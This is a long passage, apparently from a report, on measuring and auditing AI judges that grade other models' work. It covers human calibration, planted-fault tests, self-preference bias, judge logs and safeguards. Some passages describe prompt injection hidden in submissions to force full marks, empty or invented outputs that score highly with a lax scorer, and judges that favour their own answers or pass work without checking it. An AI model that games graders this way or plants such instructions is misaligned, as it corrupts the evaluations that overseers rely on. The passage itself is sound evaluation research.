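Having people grade more work from some groups than others can help further, but using the judge's confidence to set each group's share is risky. In one test of whether cited evidence supported a system's answers, the judge rated the answers in its top-scoring group as almost certain to be supported, so the allocation rule cut that group's human grades from 25 to 5. People found that only 77% of those answers were supported, and the mean squared error rose by 72%. For another system, the same rule halved the error because the answers within the groups it sampled less really were uniform.

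The freelance audit also samples unequally, but the human grades justify it. The classical rule divides the sample in proportion to each group's size times the spread of its human grades. If 12 of the 43 passed deliverables and 3 of the 197 rejected ones are good, the rule would assign about 46 of 103 human grades to the passed group, more than the group contains. Grading the whole group is therefore close to the best use of the budget. Skipping the rejected group because the judge seemed confident would repeat the mistake in the evidence test.

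### When the human graders disagree

Every method so far treats the human verdict as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that graders agree or settle their differences by a rule fixed in advance, which they list as a limitation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human labels are an unreliable gold standard, partly because annotators defer to apparent authority and overlook false information.

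Small human errors matter a lot when success is rare, for the same reason that an AI judge's do. Suppose each human grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad work. In the freelance audit, a single grader would accept about 1.2 bad deliverables on average in the sample of 60. Each would count as 3.3 deliverables in the estimate, because the sample represents all 197. This would add 1.6 percentage points to a true rate of 6.25%. A majority vote of three graders who make mistakes independently would add only 0.1 points.

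If three graders per deliverable are too expensive, one person could grade everything and two more could regrade some of it. They should regrade every deliverable that the AI judge rejected but the first person accepted, since each one changes the estimate so much. They should also regrade a random sample of the first person's rejections, because rechecking only the acceptances can only lower the score.

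The human graders shouldn't know the AI judge's verdicts, and the evaluator should mix passed and rejected work. Otherwise the graders may defer to the judge, as some readers of the Universal Verifier's reasoning may have done, and the audit would miss the errors it is supposed to measure.

When graders disagree because of taste and none of them is wrong, the evaluator has to choose what "success" means. If one of three qualified people would accept a deliverable, it counts as a failure under majority rule, but as a third of a success if success means the chance that a randomly chosen client would accept it. The audit can estimate either quantity by using the majority vote or the average vote as the human grade. Publishing both would show how much the score depends on taste.

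### What to publish with a judged score

Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish *s*, *f* and *s* − *f* with confidence intervals, say whether the score is corrected, and state whether the calibration labels came from the model being scored or from another one. Reports should also explain what each interval covers, since an interval that covers only the choice of tasks leaves out uncertainty about the judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist whose first item is whether the AI graded another model's output or labelled other material.

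For the freelance audit, if people accepted 12 of the 43 passed deliverables and 1 of the 60 in the sample, a full report could fit in a short table:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Judged success rate | 17.9% (43 of 240) |
| Estimated true success rate | 6.4% (95% interval 5.4–11.3%) |
| Human-graded work | All 43 passed deliverables and a random 60 of the 197 rejected |
| Source of the human-graded work | GPT-5.5 only, from the same run |
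| False acceptance rate *f* | About 14% (14–15%) |
| True acceptance rate *s* | About 79% (44–92%) |
| Human procedure | Majority of three, without seeing the judge's verdict |
| What the intervals cover | Sampling of rejected work, not grader error or the choice of projects |

The estimate of *f* is precise because people have graded all the passed work and nearly everything else is bad. The estimate of *s* is very uncertain because it depends on how many of the rejected deliverables were successes. Reporting only "79%" would greatly overstate how much is known about the judge from the audit.

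Each model in a comparison needs its own version of this table. Fiedler also advises comparing the models on the same tasks, keeping each pair of results together when calculating the interval, and reporting how much *s* − *f* differs between the models. When that difference is large or *s* − *f* is small, it is better to weaken the claim than to look for the correction that gives the most convenient answer. An evaluator with no human grades for a new model can still publish the judge's pass rate if they don't call it a success rate.

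## Testing the judge itself

Human grades can correct a judge's score, but they don't show why the judge made its mistakes. To find out, an evaluator can give the judge work with a known fault, or change something that shouldn't affect the verdict. These tests save experts' time because the evaluator knows the right verdict beforehand.

### Planted faults

The REFLECT benchmark used planted faults to compare judges of research reports. An evaluator can test a single judge the same way, by planting faults in copies of work that people have accepted. The judge's catch rate is the share of faulty versions it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of unaltered versions it rejects. The evaluator needs both rates, because a judge that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

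MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, ran a test of this kind on its own judges. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 AI judges, each of which looks for one type of failure, such as a false claim or a response that breaks off. The team created 570 responses with severe, unmistakable failures, 12 to 79 for each judge, and people reviewed every one. The team also used 2,482 invented cases to measure how often the judges raised flags on a wider range of work.

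The original judges caught 73% to 100% of the severe failures. Their main problem was false alarms. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags they raised on the second set were justified. In live use, a second model rechecked 140,000 of their reported failures and disagreed with 94% of them. The Center for AI Safety's judge had the opposite problem, missed failures, because most of the work it graded was bad, while most of MagicSchool's was good.

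MagicSchool then chose a judge model for each type of failure and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear failures counted. For 16 of the 21 types, it also ran the judge three to five times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. Flags on the second set fell to 88, of which 43 were justified, and the judges caught all 570 severe failures.

The perfect catch rate applies only to unmistakable failures. A judge that catches 12 out of 12 could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The team had also adjusted the judges using the same cases. Six of the new instruction sets require a failure to dominate the response before it counts. That rule would work badly for an engineering drawing, where one wrong dimension can make a part useless.

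Planting faults of varying subtlety tests a judge more thoroughly. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) tested four judges on programs with planted bugs and on programs with harmless edits. All four could tell the two apart. When the bug was a wrong arithmetic operation, the judges' scores fell by 0.67 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The subtlest bug, a number type too small for large values, lowered Gemini's score by only 0.22, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the other three judges.

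Planted faults can also test a judge one criterion at a time. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch, a job that can take a specialist up to 33 hours. They tested their judge on pairs of clean and faulty spreadsheets covering 109 criteria. It missed 3.4% of the violations and raised false alarms on 0.31% of the criteria that were met. If false alarms were independent, a perfect spreadsheet judged on 100 criteria would still have a 27% chance of at least one, so the benchmark lets a spreadsheet pass with a few violations.

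A catch rate on planted faults can't replace 1 − *f* in the correction formula, because real bad work contains a different mix of faults. The earlier *MBABench* (2026) therefore tested its judge on real attempts as well as planted errors. On the real attempts, the judge agreed with 92% of 408 expert annotations. In one of these attempts, the agent made a mistake that few people would think to plant. It added up the wrong range of quarters but still got the expected total, because the quarterly figures were so similar.

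### A planted-fault test for a CAD file

Suppose an engineer has accepted a 3D model of a bracket assembly, along with its drawing and a render. The brief allows the spacing between two bolt holes to be off by 0.1 mm. An evaluator could make nine faulty copies:

| Fault | Obvious | Moderate | Subtle | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dimension | Holes 20 mm too far apart | 2 mm too far apart | 0.3 mm too far apart | Measure the model |
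| Missing part | No back plate | One of eight bolts missing | No washer inside a closed joint | Compare the assembly with the parts list |
| Render that doesn't match | Picture of another bracket | One hole on the wrong side | Rounded edge in the picture, square edge in the model | View the model from the same angle |

The test also needs harmless edits, such as moving a hole by 0.02 mm, renaming a part or changing the lighting in the render. If the judge rejects copies with these edits, it is raising false alarms.

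The evaluator must make sure each copy contains only the intended fault. If someone moves a hole but leaves the old spacing on the drawing, the judge could catch the mismatch without checking the dimension against the brief. The judge also shouldn't see the original file, because it could then find the fault by comparing the two versions. Judges like the Center for AI Safety's receive a professional's deliverable as a reference, so the evaluator could test them by planting faults in AI deliverables that people had accepted.

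Which errors a judge misses helps explain why it misses them. A judge that notices a 20 mm error but misses the 2 mm and 0.3 mm errors is probably looking at pictures without measuring anything. If it catches every wrong dimension but no mismatched render, it may be opening the model without comparing it with the render.

Tests of a judge should include omissions in particular, because they are harder to catch than false statements: there is no text for the judge to question. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) planted errors in reports on medical scans. The judges found most of the false statements, but they undercounted the missing findings when more than one was missing.

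Ten different assemblies would give ten copies of each fault in the table. If the judge caught all ten copies of one fault, its true catch rate for that fault could still be as low as 69%, so even this test would reveal only large weaknesses. It would also miss any type of fault that the evaluator hadn't thought of.

### Changing the order, the judge or the submission

When a judge compares two works, the evaluator can swap their order and ask again. If the judge changes its choice, position influenced at least one of the verdicts. The test misses errors that don't depend on order, since a judge that always prefers the more polished report will choose it both times.

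Regrading the same work with a different judge model shows how much the score depends on the judge. When a supplier upgraded a judge model that MagicSchool used, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses had not become less accurate. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of legal grading, cites a case in which model updates changed a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Evaluators can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of work and regrading it after each update. But two judges that agree may share the same errors.

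An empty or irrelevant submission should score close to zero. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on ComtradeBench, which measures whether agents can collect complete trade records from an unreliable source. An empty data file with a tidy description and activity log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. The scorer was an ordinary program, not an AI judge, and it checked the format and the agent's own description without comparing the records with the true data. An AI judge that trusts an agent's closing message could fail in a similar way.

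Evaluators can also hide an instruction in the work, such as a sentence telling the judge to give full marks. Nagl cites a study in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against judges that used rubrics. Passing all these tests is only a minimum standard, because a judge might give zero to an empty CAD file and still accept a part that doesn't fit.

A more demanding test changes the evidence behind the work. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) edited the data that AI agents analysed, without telling the judge. By the study's measure, the benchmark score hardly changed after edits that should have made no difference (0.02). It changed strongly when the edits reversed the evidence (0.67), but only weakly when they removed it (0.22).

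### Self-preference across 20 models

A judge that often chooses its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two explanations by comparing only answers of about equal quality.

Twenty models answered the same 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. Its self-preference is

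β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs written by two other models, with one answer designated as the target. It is the share of these pairs in which the judge chose the target both times.

| Judge | Chose its own answer both times (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Self-preference (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
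| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Some of these judges could hardly tell good answers from bad ones, so their results mean little. Kimi K2 Thinking appeared to be biased against itself, but when one of two answers was clearly better, it chose that one only 51% of the time.

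The baseline also doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Each answer in a pair takes its turn as the target, so ρ₀ is half the share of pairs in which the judge made the same choice in both orders. It therefore corrects only for inconsistency. If other judges also preferred LongCat's answers in these pairs, the 30.7 points would partly measure the appeal of its style. Having the other models judge the same pairs would show whether they do.

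The judgement that answers are of "equal" quality also comes from two AI models, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. When three experts grouped answers that were hard to tell apart, their groups agreed with the AI scores on 79.8% of pairs.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference bias by making judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. The bias fell by 31.5% on average for four models with strong self-preference. The study used short chat answers, and both the size and the direction of the bias varied between models, so an evaluator would have to test a judge on CAD files to find out whether it favours the ones it made.

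### Records of what the judge did

A judge with tools leaves a log of the files it opened, the commands it ran and the images it viewed. A program could search this log to check whether the judge opened the bracket's 3D model and measured the hole spacing. A person could then check whether each reason in the verdict refers to a file, a part or a measurement. The log would also show if a judge passed the faked bathroom render without opening the 3D file.

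The log should also include everything the judge received. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, the judge received only the first 1,200 characters of each message or tool output. If the whole record was longer than 40,000 characters, it received only the first and last 20,000. It could not detect mistakes in the omitted text.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of agents that used electronic health records. Judges needed to see the record system's actual responses to find errors that weren't visible in the final answer. Seeing the agent's own reasoning helped little. Checking the log for whether the judge looked at those responses is therefore more useful than checking how much text it read.

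A judge that looks only at the result can also miss errors of timing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators with human labels on 2,160 agent runs. People confirmed 11 runs in which the agent had committed itself too early, and the AI judges passed 9 to 11 of them. Eleven cases are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they can serve as test cases for future judges.

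A judge's reasons can also contradict its verdict. MagicSchool used fixed rules to discard some flags that the judge's own reasons contradicted. The same check could find the opposite error, where the judge describes a serious flaw but still passes the work, as happened with some university proofs.

A judge's verdict is easier to check when the judge quotes the evidence for each mark. Nagl separates three questions about each quotation: whether the passage exists, whether it means what the judge claims, and whether it justifies the points. A program can check only the first. Similarly, a log may prove that a judge opened the bracket file, but not that it interpreted its contents correctly.

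### Asking people to check only one claimed error

Sometimes no expert has the time or ability to grade a whole piece of work. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking counts an answer as correct unless another model can point to a specific error, and people check only the claimed error. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, tested it on eight models in 44 areas of mathematics:

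1. Each model writes one question per area and answers it, which gives 352 questions.
2. The other seven models look for errors in the author's answer and for flaws in the question. If any objection holds up, the question is dropped.
3. The other models answer the remaining questions. The author of each question either accepts an answer or names a specific problem, such as a false step or a missing explanation.
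4. The two models debate the objection for up to five turns each. Models not involved in the dispute then vote on it.
5. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, a person decides whether that one objection is valid.

A statistical model then estimates how good each AI model is at answering questions and how hard its own questions are. The experiment took about 90 hours of human work in total. The ranking for answering questions had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with those from three mathematics contests. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with a single model, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, the ranking barely changed.

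An answer may survive only because nobody found its error. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and 160 of the 3,779 pairs were contradictory, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The count misses cases where both models made the same mistake. People also never see an objection when the models vote on it unanimously, so an error that all the voting models share could stand.

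If the accepted objections are sound, the share of answers without one is an upper limit on the share that are correct and clearly explained. For CAD work, the method would suit an objection such as "these holes are 3 mm too far apart", which a person could check in a minute. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a floor plan is convenient, because there may be no single error to point to.

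### Screening judges without reference grades

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, wanted to discard unsuitable judges before asking experts for help. They were developing an AI coach for dental hygiene students and had two small models to choose between. Five AI judges scored the models' responses on seven measures, including correctness and safety. Three of the judges could run on the institution's own computers, and two were larger commercial models. The procedure has six stages:

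1. Decide what to measure, and leave anything that code can check to code.
2. Look for missing scores, invalid scores and judges that give everything the same mark.
3. Compare each local judge's agreement with the commercial judges to the agreement between the two commercial judges.
4. Test whether judges favour models from their own family or models trained on their own family's data.
5. Check whether the choice of model depends on the judge or on how the data are handled.
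6. Have experts grade the work independently and compare the judges with them.

Two of the three local judges passed the third stage, each passing six of the seven measures. The other judge passed only one measure. No judge met the criterion for favouritism. The judges didn't clearly separate the two coaching models, so the researchers chose one provisionally.

The screening also uncovered problems that average scores would have hidden. Thirty-five responses ran to the length limit, and nearly all ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four judges gave these responses much lower marks for relevance, but the local judge that failed the third stage gave them 0.98 out of 1, almost the same as normal responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial judge, rated them slightly more complete than normal responses.

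DeShong and colleagues have not carried out the sixth stage, so nobody knows whether the surviving judges are accurate. The third stage rewards agreement even when the judges share a mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented facts in 39 responses where no other judge did, and it may have raised false alarms or caught errors the others missed. The pass rule is also too easy to meet with little data. A local judge passes unless the researchers can detect that it agrees less than the commercial judges do, and small samples make differences harder to detect.

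### Seven safeguards, applied to the earlier cases

Nagl combines several of these tests in a proposal for grading law exams with AI. The proposal has seven safeguards, and the table covers how each would have worked in cases from law and other fields.

| Safeguard | What it might have caught | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric of small criteria that the examiner writes or reviews | The Polish judgment that misidentified the central legal issue, if the rubric made this a fatal error | Pumps that don't fit the pipes, if no criterion mentions them |
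| A quotation for every credit, with a program to check that it exists | Credit for something the work doesn't contain | The same Polish judgment, which really did contain the passage that the judge excused |
| Probes with empty, altered or manipulative answers | Judges that overlook swapped citations or a render that doesn't match its model | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Repeated runs with different judges and rubrics | GPT-5.4's changed marks on 16% of the psychology essays | The pull towards middle marks, which all three judges shared |
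| Calibration against independent human grades | The approval of invalid feedback on student programs | The Center for AI Safety's overstatement on new models |
| An examiner who reads every answer and makes the decision | Any fault that the examiner would notice | Faults that the examiner overlooks after seeing the judge's mark |
| A log of the judge's version, instructions, evidence and changes | A judge that never opened the bathroom's 3D file | Everything, if nobody reads the log |

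Calibration would have caught more of these failures than any other method. Nagl recommends repeating it when the judge model changes, but the Center for AI Safety's case showed that evaluators also need to repeat it for each new model they grade.

Having the judge refer only doubtful cases to a person would not have been enough in the Polish study. Nagl's proposal flags marks near the pass mark, contradictions and criteria the judge couldn't apply. But the judge marked the failed judgments far above the pass mark, so the first flag would not have applied. The reliable protection was the rule that an examiner reads every answer, though nobody has tested how often examiners correct a judge that is confidently wrong.

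That rule also removes much of the saving, which can be small even without it. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined grading was as accurate as human grading alone.
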